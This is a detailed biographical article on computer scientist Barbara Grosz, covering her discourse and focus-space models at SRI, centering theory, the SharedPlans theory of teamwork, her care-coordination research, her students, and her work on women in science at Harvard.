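# Barbara Grosz: career, research and public views

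## From Berkeley to SRI: how Grosz came to study dialogue

Barbara J. Grosz is an American computer scientist who studies how people and computer systems understand each other in conversation and joint work. In the 1970s she built some of the first computational models of discourse, meaning connected language longer than a sentence, such as a conversation or a story. She did this at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI, later SRI International), a non-profit in Menlo Park, California. Her field was natural-language processing, which develops computer systems that interpret or produce human language. In 1986 she moved to Harvard, where she and her colleagues developed a theory of teamwork called SharedPlans. She later ran the Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study and helped bring ethics lessons into computer science courses. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave her its Lifetime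 Achievement Award in 2017.

The dates below follow Grosz's curriculum vitae of August 2024.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1969 | A.B. in mathematics, Cornell University |
| 1971 | M.A. in computer science, University of California, Berkeley |
| 1973–77 | Research mathematician, Artificial Intelligence Center, SRI |
| 1977 | Ph.D. in computer science, Berkeley |
| 1977–86 | Computer scientist at SRI, rising to program director and senior staff scientist |
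| 1986–2001 | Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science, Harvard |
| 2001–11 | Radcliffe Institute: dean of science, then interim dean (2007), then dean (2008) |
| 2001–19 | Higgins Professor of Natural Sciences, Harvard |
| 2019–24 | Higgins Research Professor |
| 2024– | Higgins Professor, emerita |

Readers looking for her earliest papers, from 1974 and 1975, will find them under the name Barbara Deutsch.

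### A children's story

Grosz said in a 2009 interview, ACM-W's *Spotlight On Barbara J. Grosz*, that she got into computing "entirely by accident". A seventh-grade teacher who taught binary arithmetic was the first person to tell her that girls could do math. She remembered that class fondly, so she sat in on John Hopcroft's computer science course at Cornell, and a summer job at IBM strengthened her interest.

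Grosz began in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, but Alan Kay, who worked on educational uses of computers at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, drew her away from it. *Barbara Grosz*, a short profile from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, dates her introduction to natural-language processing to her work with Kay there. Kay suggested that for her thesis she build a system that reads a children's story and then retells it from one character's point of view. In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?*, a 2018 essay based on her award lecture, Grosz recalled discovering that children's stories are harder to understand than ordinary discourse because they are full of cultural and social lessons. As far as she knew in 2018, nobody had met Kay's challenge, though chatbots now produce such retellings on request.

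Around the time Grosz saw how hard the stories were, Bill Paxton and Ann Robinson recruited her to SRI's speech understanding group, led by Don Walker, to build the part of the system that handled discourse. They argued that dialogue about a task is simpler than a children's story, which Grosz judged correct. They also argued that speech is easier than text because it carries more information, which she judged wrong, "at least at the time".

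Grosz had never formally studied AI or linguistics, and she credited Paxton, Ann Robinson, Jane Robinson and Gary Hendrix with teaching her a great deal about both. Her official adviser was at Berkeley, where the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Martin H. Graham* page lists her among Graham's six doctoral students, but her research grew out of the group at SRI.

That group was part of a five-year program, begun in 1971, in which the Defense Department's research agency paid several teams to build systems that could understand continuous speech. The sound signal alone was too ambiguous, so the systems were to use grammar, meaning and context to rule out misheard words. Grosz wrote that everyone involved knew context mattered, but that nobody had yet worked out how to put it into a computer program.

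### The air compressor experiments

Designers of a system that talks with people need to know how people would talk to it, but they can't record those conversations until the system exists. Walker, Paxton and colleagues (1976) called this a "Catch-22" in *Speech Understanding Research*, the project's final report. Grosz, who wrote the chapter on discourse, got around the problem by having an expert stand in for the future computer and guide an apprentice through work on a small air compressor. The apprentices had never seen the compressor before and ranged from complete novices to amateur car mechanics.

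Such a study, in which a person believes they are talking to a computer but a hidden human is answering, is now called a Wizard of Oz experiment. Grosz believed hers were the first; a group at Johns Hopkins University coined the name several years later. In her 2018 description, the expert and the apprentice, who thought the expert was a computer, sat in separate rooms, communicated by teletype, and had a camera for still pictures.

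The 1976 report has a more mixed set of ten task dialogues. In one, the two people shared a room and could see each other. In three, they talked freely but the expert could not see the work. In three more, they communicated only through a go-between, and the apprentice knew that the computer was a simulation. In the last three, the apprentice believed the computer was real, and the team confirmed this belief after each session before revealing the truth. The apprentice spoke aloud, the go-between typed the words for the expert, and the expert typed replies that the go-between read back. The television camera faced a blank wall until the expert asked for a picture.

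Grosz reported that people spoke differently when they thought a computer was listening. With three dialogues per condition, this is more an observation than a measurement, but she wanted to learn which linguistic devices a system would have to handle, not to gather statistics.

In a second set of recordings, people questioned a database about American, British and Soviet naval ships to solve an assigned problem. Only the questioner had a problem to solve, and the questions could come in almost any order, so one utterance depended little on the last. The compressor work, by contrast, broke down into subtasks with fixed relations between them, both people were responsible for finishing it, and successive utterances were tightly linked. Deutsch (1975) had already claimed on this basis, in *Establishing Context in Task-Oriented Dialogs*, that the structure of a dialogue about a task closely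 parallels the structure of the task.

### Which screw?

An exchange about removing a flywheel shows the practical use of that claim. Grosz returned to it for forty years, and *Focusing in Dialog* (1978) goes through all 25 lines.

The expert tells the apprentice to remove the flywheel. When the apprentice asks how, the expert says to loosen the two setscrews that hold the wheel to its shaft, then pull the wheel off. They then take a long detour because the apprentice can find only one setscrew, turns out to be looking at the wrong wheel, and then struggles with an awkward tool. The apprentice finally reports that the two screws are loose, "but I'm having trouble getting the wheel off". The expert recommends a wheelpuller, a tool with jaws that grip the wheel, and checks that the apprentice can recognize one. The expert then tells the apprentice to loosen "the screw in the center", place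 the jaws around the hub, and tighten the screw onto the shaft.

The only screws anyone has mentioned are the setscrews. Yet the expert means a screw on the wheelpuller.

Grosz's explanation rests on focus of attention, the objects and purposes that speakers treat as relevant at a given point in a discourse. Her model gathers those objects into "focus spaces", one for each part of the dialogue. In the later version of the model the spaces form a stack, like a pile of trays: a new part of the conversation puts a space on top, and finishing that part takes the space off again. Applied to the flywheel, the stack changes like this:

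| Point in the dialogue | Focus spaces, newest first |
|---|---|
| Expert asks for the flywheel to come off | Removing the flywheel (flywheel) |
| Work on the setscrews | Loosening (two setscrews); removing the flywheel |
| Apprentice says the screws are loose but the wheel is stuck | Pulling the wheel off (wheel, shaft); removing the flywheel |
| Expert recommends the wheelpuller | Pulling the wheel off (wheel, shaft, wheelpuller); removing the flywheel |

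In the third row, the first half of the apprentice's sentence closes the loosening step, which removes the setscrews from the stack. The word "but" signals the move to the next step. So when the expert then says "the screw", the setscrews are no longer candidates.

Grosz gave two accounts of the words "in the center". In 2018 she argued that there were only two setscrews, and that one of two objects cannot be in the center. In a 1978 footnote she said that the phrase distinguishes the wheelpuller's screw from other screws on the wheelpuller, not from the setscrews. The older account is better. Later in the same instruction, the expert says only "the screw" and still means the wheelpuller's screw, so shared attention alone must exclude the setscrews.

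Shared attention is not always enough. Grosz noted that some readers who did not know the tool found the passage baffling, because they had to know or guess that a wheelpuller has a screw. Shared attention can also fail without either person noticing. While the apprentice was looking at the motor pulley, the expert's directions for finding the second setscrew (about ninety degrees around the hub from the first) were correct but useless. People generally speak as though they share a focus, and they discover otherwise only when something goes badly wrong.

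Pronouns were an even starker example. A session would open with an instruction to assemble the air compressor. Half an hour later, with no mention of the compressor in between, the expert would say "Plug it in" or "See if it works". Every successful assembly ended in one of these two ways. The apprentices had no trouble understanding that "it" meant the compressor, even in a room full of equipment, and people who read the transcripts have no trouble either.

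Grammar teachers recommend matching a pronoun to the last thing mentioned that agrees with it in number and gender. Under that rule, the pronoun here would refer to whichever bolt or pipe was mentioned last. Searching back half an hour would not help, because the search would also include every part and tool mentioned since then. With focus spaces, the objects in each subtask drop out of consideration when the subtask ends, leaving only the space for the whole job, which contains the compressor.

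Outside workshops, too, a pronoun doesn't always refer to the nearest noun that fits. Grosz borrowed a story fragment from Livia Polanyi and Remko Scha in which a speaker says that John left the groceries, breaks off to scold some children, and resumes with "And I put them away after he left". Although the children are the nearest plural, listeners recognize from the speaker's intonation that the scolding was an aside and take "them" to mean the groceries.

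### The thesis

In her Berkeley thesis, *The Representation and Use Of Focus In Dialogue Understanding*, Grosz (1977) turned these observations into a design for a program. SRI's system stored its knowledge as a semantic network, a web of points representing objects and events, joined by labeled links. A focus space marks off the part of the network that matters for the current stretch of dialogue. To interpret a definite noun phrase, such as "the wrench", which a hearer is expected to match with a particular thing, the program searches that part first. This makes the right answer more likely and saves time, a benefit that Grosz (1977) stressed in a conference paper, *The Representation and Use of Focus in a System for Understanding Dialogs*.

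Some things are relevant to a dialogue before anyone mentions them, so the program distinguished explicit focus, for what had already been mentioned, from implicit focus, for the objects and smaller actions involved in the task under discussion. It used a model of the task to determine when to move from one focus space to the next.

The thesis called all of this global focus. It also dealt with immediate focus, which comes from the wording of the previous utterance. If someone asks "Who owns the carrier?" and then says only "The submarine?", the program uses the form of the first question to interpret the fragment as "Who owns the submarine?"

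A year later Grosz openly acknowledged the program's limitations. It tracked shifts of focus only through its model of the task and did not use linguistic cues such as that "but". It required an exact match between a description and an object, whereas people accept an approximate one. It also did not separate the speaker's beliefs from the hearer's. The most serious limitation was that it relied on a task model, such as an assembly plan, which most conversations don't have.

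### From tasks to discourse in general

She developed her answer to that last problem with Candace Sidner, who had been working on pronouns at MIT. In 1986 they published the tripartite model, which describes any discourse through three connected components. The linguistic structure is the utterances, grouped into segments much as sentences are grouped into paragraphs. The intentional structure is the purpose behind each segment and the relations among those purposes. The attentional state is the changing record of what the participants are attending to, and the stack of focus spaces is its global level.

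Purposes now replaced the task model. One purpose dominates another when achieving the second helps to achieve the first, and one may also have to come before another. Removing the flywheel dominates both loosening the setscrews and pulling off the wheel, and the loosening has to come first. These relations determine how segments nest, and so when spaces go onto the stack and come off it. Because arguments and anecdotes also have purposes, the account can apply to them as well as to conversations about working on a compressor.

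The drawback is that the hearer must work out the purposes, which speakers seldom state. Grosz and Sidner tried to extend existing methods for recognizing one speaker's plan, but found that they couldn't explain the structure of a dialogue by combining individual plans, which led them to develop SharedPlans.

The model gained support from a kind of evidence that had not been used to build it. Julia Hirschberg and Janet Pierrehumbert showed that pitch range, loudness and timing correlate with the global and local structures of speech, meaning that speakers mark the boundaries of segments with their voices.

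Local focus concerns smaller shifts of attention within a segment. Sidner and Grosz preferred to call it "immediate focus" because "local focus" was a tongue twister. Sidner had used it to limit what a pronoun might refer to. Separately, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein had asked which entity is central to a sentence and how a change of center affects how much a listener must infer. Joshi invited Grosz to the University of Pennsylvania for the first half of 1982, and she, Joshi and Weinstein merged the two lines of work into centering, a theory of how attention moves between entities from one utterance to the next and how this governs pronouns. They published a first version in 1983 and the full statement in 1995.

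In centering theory, the entities in each utterance are ranked, and in English the grammatical subject usually ranks high. The highest-ranked entity that the next utterance also mentions becomes that utterance's center, its link to what came before. The main rule about pronouns is that if an utterance uses a pronoun for anything carried over from the previous one, it must also use a pronoun for the center. In "Maria phoned the plumber. She told him the tap was leaking," Maria is the center of the second sentence, and "she" follows the rule. "Maria phoned the plumber. Maria told him the tap was leaking" breaks it by using a pronoun only for the plumber, and a reader may wonder for a moment whether there are two Marias. Grosz tested the idea with the psychologist Peter Gordon and L. A. Gillom in experiments published in 1993, in which people read sentences more slowly when a repeated name appeared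 where the theory called for a pronoun. A second rule says that discourse is easier to follow when it stays with one center than when it keeps changing. Other researchers have since examined the theory's predictions in German, Hebrew, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and many other languages.

The term "centering" avoided confusion, because linguists already used "focus" for several other things. Michael Halliday used it for the part of a sentence that stands out, and the Prague School used it for one half of a division between topic and focus that relates a sentence to the discourse around it. Grosz's global focus covers a whole segment and mainly affects phrases like "the screw", while centering covers the step from one utterance to the next and mainly affects pronouns. The division is not perfect, because a pronoun can also depend on much earlier dialogue. In "Plug it in", "it" refers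 to something from half an hour earlier that the previous sentence could not supply.

### Two doubters

When Noam Chomsky, the leading theorist of grammar, heard about Grosz's thesis research, he told her that the problem was interesting but that she would never succeed, because dialogue could not be formalized. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told her that understanding people's cognitive processes was irrelevant to AI. Grosz told both stories from memory some forty years later to encourage graduate students, saying that senior researchers "may have their own biases and be wrong".

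Grosz in effect answered Chomsky with her thesis, which formalized one part of dialogue, for one kind of conversation, well enough for a program to use it. That refutes a flat "never", though it falls well short of formalizing dialogue as a whole. She answered McCarthy directly, arguing that human cognition does matter to anyone interested in how language is used, and she admits that she failed to persuade him. Later events have not settled their disagreement. Today's chatbots hold long conversations without a hand-built stack of focus spaces, which favors McCarthy, but they learned to do so from enormous amounts of human language, and Grosz had been urging close attention to how people really talk.

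### Running a program at SRI

Work on assembly dialogues continued after the speech program ended. *Interpreting Natural-Language Utterances In Dialogs About Tasks* (Robinson, Appelt et al., 1980), which Grosz co-wrote, covered three years of research and dealt with a harder version of the problem, in which the system had to track the progress of the physical work as well as the shifting conversation. Grosz became a senior computer scientist in 1981 and took charge of SRI's program in natural language and representation in 1982.

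Her other large project of that period, TEAM, was an interface that let people question a database in ordinary English. She presented it in 1983 and published a full account with Douglas Appelt, Paul Martin and Fernando Pereira in 1987. Its main advantage was that it was "transportable", meaning that it could be moved to a new database without rebuilding the language system. TEAM also returned her to the kind of exchange that had shown the least structure in her 1970s recordings. In 2018 she remarked that the database query applications of earlier decades "lacked grounding in dialogue purpose", a criticism that presumably applies to TEAM as well.

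In 1983 Grosz co-founded the Center for the Study of Language and Information, a joint venture of SRI and Stanford University. She sat on its executive committee and was one of its principal researchers until 1986, when she left for Harvard.

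## Research at Harvard on teamwork, and the people who shared it

Grosz joined Harvard in 1986 as Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science, and over the next few years her main subject changed from dialogue to collaboration. In her 2018 essay, she wrote that she made the change because modeling dialogue required a model of how people act together, and because speech recognition and the programs that extracted meaning from sentences were too weak to take dialogue systems much further. By 2018 both technologies had improved enough for her to return to dialogue.

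### Why two plans don't add up to one

By the early 1980s, AI researchers had methods for working out the plan behind a remark. In an example Grosz adapted from Bertram Bruce, someone says that the rhubarb has holes, and the listener replies, "So?" The speaker hoped the listener would get rid of the bugs, and a good dialogue system would have to recognize that. The existing methods mostly handled one or two utterances at a time, and they assumed a single planner who speaks to further a goal.

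Grosz and Sidner had concluded that adding together individual plans could not explain a dialogue. When they presented SharedPlans as the alternative, several researchers in planning and reasoning told them to think harder. Examples from dialogue didn't convince these critics, so Grosz and Sidner turned to toy blocks, a standard test case in AI. In their example, two players build a tower together, one with blue blocks and the other with red. The first player could have a plan for placing the blue blocks, with gaps where the red ones go, and the second could have the reverse. Together the two plans describe the finished tower. But neither plan gives its owner a reason to care whether the other player's blocks get placed, so if a red block rolls off the table, nothing in the blue player's plan calls for picking it up.

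Grosz says some of the critics later realized that she and Sidner were right and developed their own models of teamwork, though this is only her side of the dispute. The critics could also fairly point out that the finished theory is made up of individuals' beliefs and intentions and doesn't give the group a mind of its own. Those intentions include a kind that single-agent planning had left out.

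### What SharedPlans requires

In AI planning, an agent (a person or a program that acts) has a plan if it knows a way to do something, can carry out the steps, and intends to do so. Grosz called the way of doing it a "recipe", a term she took from the planning researcher Martha Pollack. She and Sarit Kraus, an Israeli computer scientist, added a second kind of intention. Besides intending *to* do something, an agent can intend *that* something happen, even when somebody else has to do it.

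Her example was a professor and a student writing a paper together. The student intends to write his sections, and the professor intends that he be able to write them. She doesn't plan his paragraphs, but she can't ask him for a software demonstration in the week of the deadline, and she may help if he gets stuck.

SharedPlans uses both sorts of intention in its five requirements for teamwork. Another of Grosz's examples, in which Phil and Betsy agree to make dinner, shows why each requirement matters. Phil is responsible for the main course and Betsy for the appetizer, and they will make dessert together.

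| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each member commits to the group's carrying out the activity | Phil stays at the library past dinnertime and doesn't tell Betsy |
| The members agree on a recipe, at least in outline | Phil thinks pasta is a complete dinner, while Betsy is counting on dessert |
| They agree on who does what, given what each can do | Both cook a main course, and nobody makes an appetizer |
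| Each member commits to their own subtasks | Betsy accepts the appetizer but never gets around to making it |
| The members commit to each other's success | Phil uses the pan that he knows Betsy needs |

In the formal theory, the commitments are intentions and the agreements are mutual beliefs. For example, Phil and Betsy both believe there will be dessert, each believes the other believes it, and so on. The recipe can be incomplete, because teams usually start work before settling everything and revise as they go.

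Commitments also depend on ability, since an agent can't intend to do something it can't do, and this explains much of ordinary conversation. In her 1994 Harvard thesis, Karen Lochbaum used SharedPlans to model the purposes behind a dialogue. Her approach explains why the apprentice in the flywheel dialogue asks how to remove the wheel. The apprentice doesn't yet know a recipe, so the pair take on a smaller shared plan for the apprentice to learn one. The long discussion of the setscrews serves another such plan, because the apprentice also has to be able to identify the parts.

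The original version of the theory, which Grosz and Sidner published in 1990, covered two agents. Grosz and Kraus extended it in 1996 to any number of agents and to more complicated recipes, in an 89-page paper that won a prize in 2007. Luke Hunsberger, one of Grosz's doctoral students, then revised the definitions so that researchers could prove properties of SharedPlans. In 2006 he and Grosz added an account of how a group makes decisions, which the earlier versions had not specified.

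Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had published a different theory, "Teamwork", in 1991. It centers on a joint intention and specifies more directly when teammates must communicate. In *Personalized Change Awareness* (2019), Amir, Grosz and colleagues summarize the joint intentions model as requiring teammates to communicate to establish the intention, when they achieve the goal, and when one of them learns that the goal is out of reach. Designers can turn such conditions into program rules fairly easily, and STEAM, a system for teams of software agents, drew on them.

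In SharedPlans, communication follows from the commitments. If Phil intends that Betsy succeed, he has a reason to tell her that the oven is broken. Grosz saw a practical case for this looser approach. The designers of one mobile computing system had the host computer check whether a mobile machine was still taking part, instead of requiring the mobile machine to report any change. A strict rule that whoever drops out must announce it would exclude that design. Grosz still considered the two theories closely related, though they differ in details.

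### Collaboration by design

Grosz made the case for this research in her 1994 presidential address to AAAI, "Collaborative Systems". She argued that designers must build the capacity for collaboration into a system from the start, because they can't add it later. A program that tracks only its own plan can't represent a commitment to anyone else's success, so it can't plan joint work.

In one of her examples, Bill and Leslie agree to paint their house together. Leslie will scrape and prepare the walls, and Bill will paint. When Leslie goes to the hardware store for her own supplies, she ought to consider picking up Bill's paint too, though she may decide against it, for instance if she came by bicycle. She would have no such obligation if Sharon had merely hired her to prepare the walls of Sharon's house.

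Grosz wanted computers to be more like Leslie in the first case. "You'd rather have it be your partner, not an (unthinking) servant," she told the Harvard Gazette in *AI evolution*, a profile from her time as dean of science at Radcliffe. In an example she took from Lochbaum, a user asks a system to test the connection between two machines. The system finds that one machine is down, tells the user, restarts the machine and runs the test. This is more helpful than an error message, but a network administrator might want to be asked before a program restarts anything. Under SharedPlans' second requirement, the two should have agreed on that in advance.

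The address supported its thesis with examples and arguments rather than experiments, and Grosz acknowledged cases that complicate it. Ants work together, presumably without reasoning about one another's intentions. Michael Bender and Donna Slonim had also just proved a result about robots exploring a network of one-way streets whose intersections all look alike. Two robots can learn the map in a reasonable time (polynomial in the map's size), which a single robot can't do even with a fixed number of pebbles to use as markers. The two robots don't negotiate or hold beliefs about each other, because Bender and Slonim had already worked out the cooperation when they designed the algorithm.

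Grosz therefore did not insist that every collaborative system reason explicitly with beliefs and intentions. That makes her thesis more plausible but harder to test, since almost any successful team of programs could count as having collaboration built in.

### Care teams with nobody in charge

The main practical objection to SharedPlans is that it needs detailed knowledge that real systems seldom have. Lochbaum's method needed recipes for the task, and a typical chatbot or scheduling program has none. Grosz accepted this. Other researchers, including James Allen and David Traum, had found ways to reduce the knowledge a dialogue system needs. Grosz instead used the theory as a source of design principles. Even if a program can't represent the team's plan, its designers can ask which of the five requirements the team is struggling to meet and build something that helps.

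She tested this approach mainly in the care of children with several chronic conditions. In *From Care Plans to Care Coordination* (2015), Amir, Grosz and colleagues reported on ten months of interviews and observation with 13 parents and 21 doctors, therapists and other staff, mostly at a Stanford children's hospital. Each child had 10 to 15 care providers (Grosz later said 12 to 15), who worked for different organizations.

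One sample goal was a family trip to Disneyland in three months. This would require the neurologist and others to improve the child's seizure medication, the nutritionist to change the feeding schedule so that the child could spend at least four hours off the feeding tube, and the parents to learn to use portable oxygen. Each of these steps can affect the others, yet the researchers found that providers usually set goals separately, and some set none. One parent complained that "sometimes the care plan is a set of tests". The clinic held planning meetings for whole teams, but a specialist called them "totally not scalable".

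The researchers called this kind of teamwork FLECS. The team is *flat*, with nobody in charge. Its members' work is *loosely coupled* and lasts an *extended* time, and their plans *continually* change. They work on *syncopated* schedules, so a therapist may see the child every week and a specialist only occasionally. Existing methods for deciding what teammates should tell each other assumed a known set of possible plans, which these teams never write down.

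Ofra Amir, then a doctoral student at Harvard, developed an algorithm that manages without one. Amir, Grosz and Gajos, in *Mutual Influence Potential Networks* (2016), explained it using a group of researchers who are writing a grant proposal. The program keeps a network with a point for each person and each paragraph. Whenever Alice edits a paragraph, the link between her and that paragraph gets stronger by one. If she edits three paragraphs in one sitting, the links among those three also get stronger, on the theory that paragraphs people change together probably depend on each other. When Chris opens the document the next day, the program scores each paragraph like this:

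score = α × (overall importance) + β₁ × (closeness to Chris) + β₂ × (closeness to what Chris is working on now)

A paragraph's overall importance is the total strength of its links. The closeness of two points in the network depends on the links they share. The Greek letters are weights that the designers choose. Chris sees only the few highest-scoring changes.

In the first test, the program predicted which paragraphs the next editor of a Wikipedia article would change. Averaged over 24 articles, 87.7% of its top five guesses were correct, compared with 69.5% for random guesses. The version that scored 87.7% used only overall importance, not information about the editor. A version based only on closeness to the editor scored 81.4%. Knowing the editor improved the predictions for 8 of the 24 articles, typically the longer ones. Amir and colleagues reasoned that Wikipedia editors rarely divide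 up the work, so an individual's history is a poor guide to what that person will do next. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the network than for personalization.

The second test was a simulation in which five software agents colored a graph, a set of points joined by lines, so that no two joined points had the same color. Each agent mostly worked on its own cluster of points and had information about which points were joined, but not their current colors. The algorithm could tell an agent about three recent changes, but it had no information about where the lines were. When it was given the point the agent was about to work on, 40% of the changes it chose in the first 15 rounds were relevant to the agent's next move. This rose to 69% later, after it had observed the team for a while. When it was given only the agent's identity, the later figure was 42%. Because the algorithm learns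 by observing the team, it does poorly at the start and would not suit a team whose roles change often.

The 2019 paper studied people instead of software agents. Eighteen students, in six teams of three, spent several days updating long summaries of news stories such as Brexit. When they returned to a document, they saw highlights on either all the changes since their last visit, up to five changes chosen by the algorithm, or up to five chosen at random.

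| Average result | Algorithm's picks | Random picks | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items added, out of 10 | 6.92 | 6.92 | 5.67 |
| Perceived workload (5 to 35, lower is better) | 18.2 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| Agreement that the highlights did not help (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 4.29 | 4.06 |
| Quality of the final document (1 to 3) | 2.80 | 2.75 | 2.78 |

Amir and colleagues found that people got more done with less effort when they saw fewer changes. Whether the program chose those changes by algorithm or at random made no difference to either measure. The algorithm's choices seemed more helpful to the students, and they led to slightly better documents, a statistically significant difference.

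None of these tests involved patients, but a later trial of a different tool, GoalKeeper, did. GoalKeeper addresses the lack of shared goals that the hospital interviews had revealed. During a clinic visit, it prompts parents for their wishes and worries and helps the parent and clinician turn them into at least one specific, measurable goal. Lin, Huber and colleagues, including Grosz, enrolled 67 parents and their children in the trial, reported in *Novel Web-Based Technology to Promote Goal-Setting in Complex Chronic Illness* (2026). The 11 clinicians began with usual care and switched to GoalKeeper at randomly assigned times.

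Parents rated the quality of goal-setting on a five-point scale after the visit and again a month later. The average rating held steady with GoalKeeper (up 0.03) and fell by 0.43 with usual care. This difference, the trial's main outcome, narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .06). A similar difference in ratings of overall care was significant (P = .04). More families dropped out of the GoalKeeper group (8 of 35) than the usual-care group (2 of 32), which makes the comparison less reliable. The result is encouraging but needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

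### Students and collaborators

Grosz's curriculum vitae lists twelve people whose doctorates she supervised at Harvard, from Ehud Reiter in 1990 to Sebastian Gehrmann in 2020. Reiter worked on language generation, studying how a program should describe an object. This is the reverse of the problem in Grosz's thesis, where the program had to work out which object a description referred to. Jill Nickerson took up Reiter's subject in 2005 for documents in several languages.

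Julia Hirschberg, whose research had shown that speakers mark the structure of a discourse with their voices, convinced Grosz that it was time to combine dialogue models with speech. To compare speakers, they needed many people to say much the same thing spontaneously, so they had people give directions around Boston and Cambridge. Trained annotators marked the intonation and, separately, the discourse structure, following a guide based on the tripartite model. Christine Nakatani, who completed her doctorate in 1997, worked with them on why speakers stress some words and not others. She looked at a word's grammatical role, the form of the phrase it appeared in, and whether listeners were already attending to the thing it referred to.

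Several later students worked on teams that mix people and computers. Ece Kamar's 2010 thesis included work on when a computer should interrupt a person, since an interruption may bring in useful information but also disrupts what the person is doing. Kamar, Kobi Gal and Grosz continued this work in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities For Effective Human-Computer Teamwork* (2013). Gehrmann wrote his thesis on how people and neural networks can write together. He had earlier helped develop the paragraph-tracking method that Amir's algorithm used on Wikipedia. Amir is now at the Technion in Israel.

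Gal was a postdoctoral fellow from 2006 to 2009. He, Grosz, Kraus and others created Colored Trails, a game for studying how people and software agents make decisions when they depend on each other. He also worked with Grosz on software that infers what students are trying to do in open-ended learning programs. Fei Fang was a fellow in 2016–17. Sarah Keren, who arrived in 2018, worked with Grosz on choosing what information to give an agent so that an observer can recognize its goal sooner.

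Martha Pollack earned her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1986, while Grosz was a visiting associate professor there, though people sometimes count Pollack among Grosz's Harvard students. Grosz served on the dissertation committee and describes her role as "effectively co-advisor". She uses the same words for her work with Megumi Kameyama, who applied centering to Japanese at Stanford, and with Lisa Stifelman at MIT.

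Her undergraduates included Philip Resnik, who wrote his thesis with her in 1987, and David Yarowsky, who did research with her on distinguishing the senses of a word. Both became leading figures in computational linguistics. Grosz also sat on the doctoral committees of Stanley Chen, Lillian Lee and Joshua Goodman in the late 1990s. All three worked on statistical methods for language, an approach very different from the hand-built models of her early career.

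## Offices and honors: AAAI, women in science and the Radcliffe Institute

While Grosz was developing SharedPlans, she also chaired the board of trustees of IJCAI, which runs the main international AI conference, from 1989 to 1991, and was president of AAAI, the main American AI society, from 1993 to 1995. According to ACL, she was the first woman to hold each post. John McCarthy, who had told her that human cognitive processes were irrelevant to AI, was president of AAAI ten years before her.

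### AI after the boom

By 1993 the AI boom of the mid-1980s was over, and researchers feared an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. In *Whither AI* (2005), Grosz recalled that the main challenge was to chart a path that the widest possible range of AI researchers would endorse. This meant explaining which deep intellectual problems the field could address and predicting what AI could contribute over the next decade. The predictions had to be realistic because the boom had raised expectations that AI did not meet.

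AAAI got a chance to describe such a path in 1994, when Steve Cross and Gio Wiederhold of ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, suggested a meeting to help the agency plan its support for basic AI research. AAAI asked its fellows and officers for ideas, held the meeting in April, and sent them a draft of the report. Grosz and Randall Davis, then AAAI's president-elect, edited the final version, *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994).

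The committee built its case around four kinds of system:

- **Simulations** would let crisis managers rehearse for something like Hurricane Andrew, with software playing most of the thousands of victims, firefighters and police. They would also let a student discuss the causes of the Civil War with Abraham Lincoln.
- **Information specialists** would accept vague requests in ordinary language and search many sources. A rural doctor could use one to find treatments for a rare condition, or a specialist to call.
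- **Project coaches** would be long-term members of engineering teams and keep track of the reasons for past decisions.
- **Robot teams** would clear mines and fight fires while people directed them.

Grosz and Davis expected useful but limited versions within five years and thought the full versions were "at least one to two decades away". Their caution was justified, since a simulated Lincoln that can hold a conversation and an assistant that can handle vague requests became widely available only with the chatbots of the 2020s.

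The project coach shows how the agenda differed from that of the boom years, when companies invested in expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge. A coach would not need to be an expert, because it would work with human experts. This fits the case Grosz made for collaborative systems in her presidential address that August, and "coordination and collaboration" was one of the report's seven research areas. But the agenda was not hers alone, since the committee included thirteen researchers besides the two editors.

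The report was also meant to persuade a funder. It said that AI planning methods had already helped the military deploy forces in Operation Desert Shield, and that the government's early support for computer networks in 1969 had taken 25 years to pay off. The committee asked which current investments would look wise in 2019. That summer Grosz chaired a second workshop, with the National Science Foundation, on what AI could do for the planned national information infrastructure.

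### "Memories faded"

At Harvard, Grosz spent much of her time outside research on the shortage of women in the science departments. She chaired the Faculty of Arts and Sciences' Standing Committee on the Status of Women from 1989 to 1991, and in February 1991 the committee published a report on junior faculty and graduate students in the sciences. *Women in the Sciences* (Graff and Wasserman, 1999), an article in the student newspaper, summarized the report as finding that women suffered from an antiquated hiring system, a lack of good relationships with senior professors, and "professional isolation", and that the supply of qualified women was "drying up in graduate school".

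Harvard acted on some of the recommendations, including emergency child care for faculty. Others, such as mentoring for junior faculty, lapsed. "The 1991 report recommendations were implemented initially, and then memories faded," Grosz told Polsky for *Shopping for Diversity*, another student newspaper article. A 1999 university review concluded that the problems largely remained.

Grosz was then the only tenured woman in computer science at Harvard. She told Graff and Wasserman that women were "by and large invisible to men", though she didn't think her male colleagues were slighting anyone on purpose. That year the dean of the faculty, Jeremy Knowles, chose her as one of five professors who would work with departments to recruit more women. Grosz expected the group to speed up progress. The physicist Melissa Franklin expected it to follow the usual route from task force to committee to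 report to obscurity. The fate of the 1991 recommendations gave her some grounds for that view.

### The 2005 task force

On January 14, 2005, Grosz presented Harvard's record at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference on diversity in science and engineering. In her slides, *Diversifying the S&E Workforce*, she reported that the Faculty of Arts and Sciences had 4 senior women in science and engineering in 1991–92 (3.3% of the total) and 13 in July 2004 (7.8%).

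The number grew slowly partly because a university fills few senior posts in any year. Grosz calculated that if half of Harvard's senior hires in the sciences over the previous seven years had been women, women would have made up 19% of the senior science faculty. Even if all of those hires had been women, the figure would have been only 32%.

Slow turnover was only part of the explanation. In the life sciences, women earned 30–40% of doctorates and held about 30% of junior posts but received only 17% of senior offers. In the physical sciences, they earned 10–20% of doctorates and received 13% of senior offers, roughly in line with the supply. Grosz attributed the problem to "not ill will, but not paying attention" and called for "constant vigilance". One slide quotes a student on the study groups that science students rely on: "They said I could join, but never told me when they were meeting."

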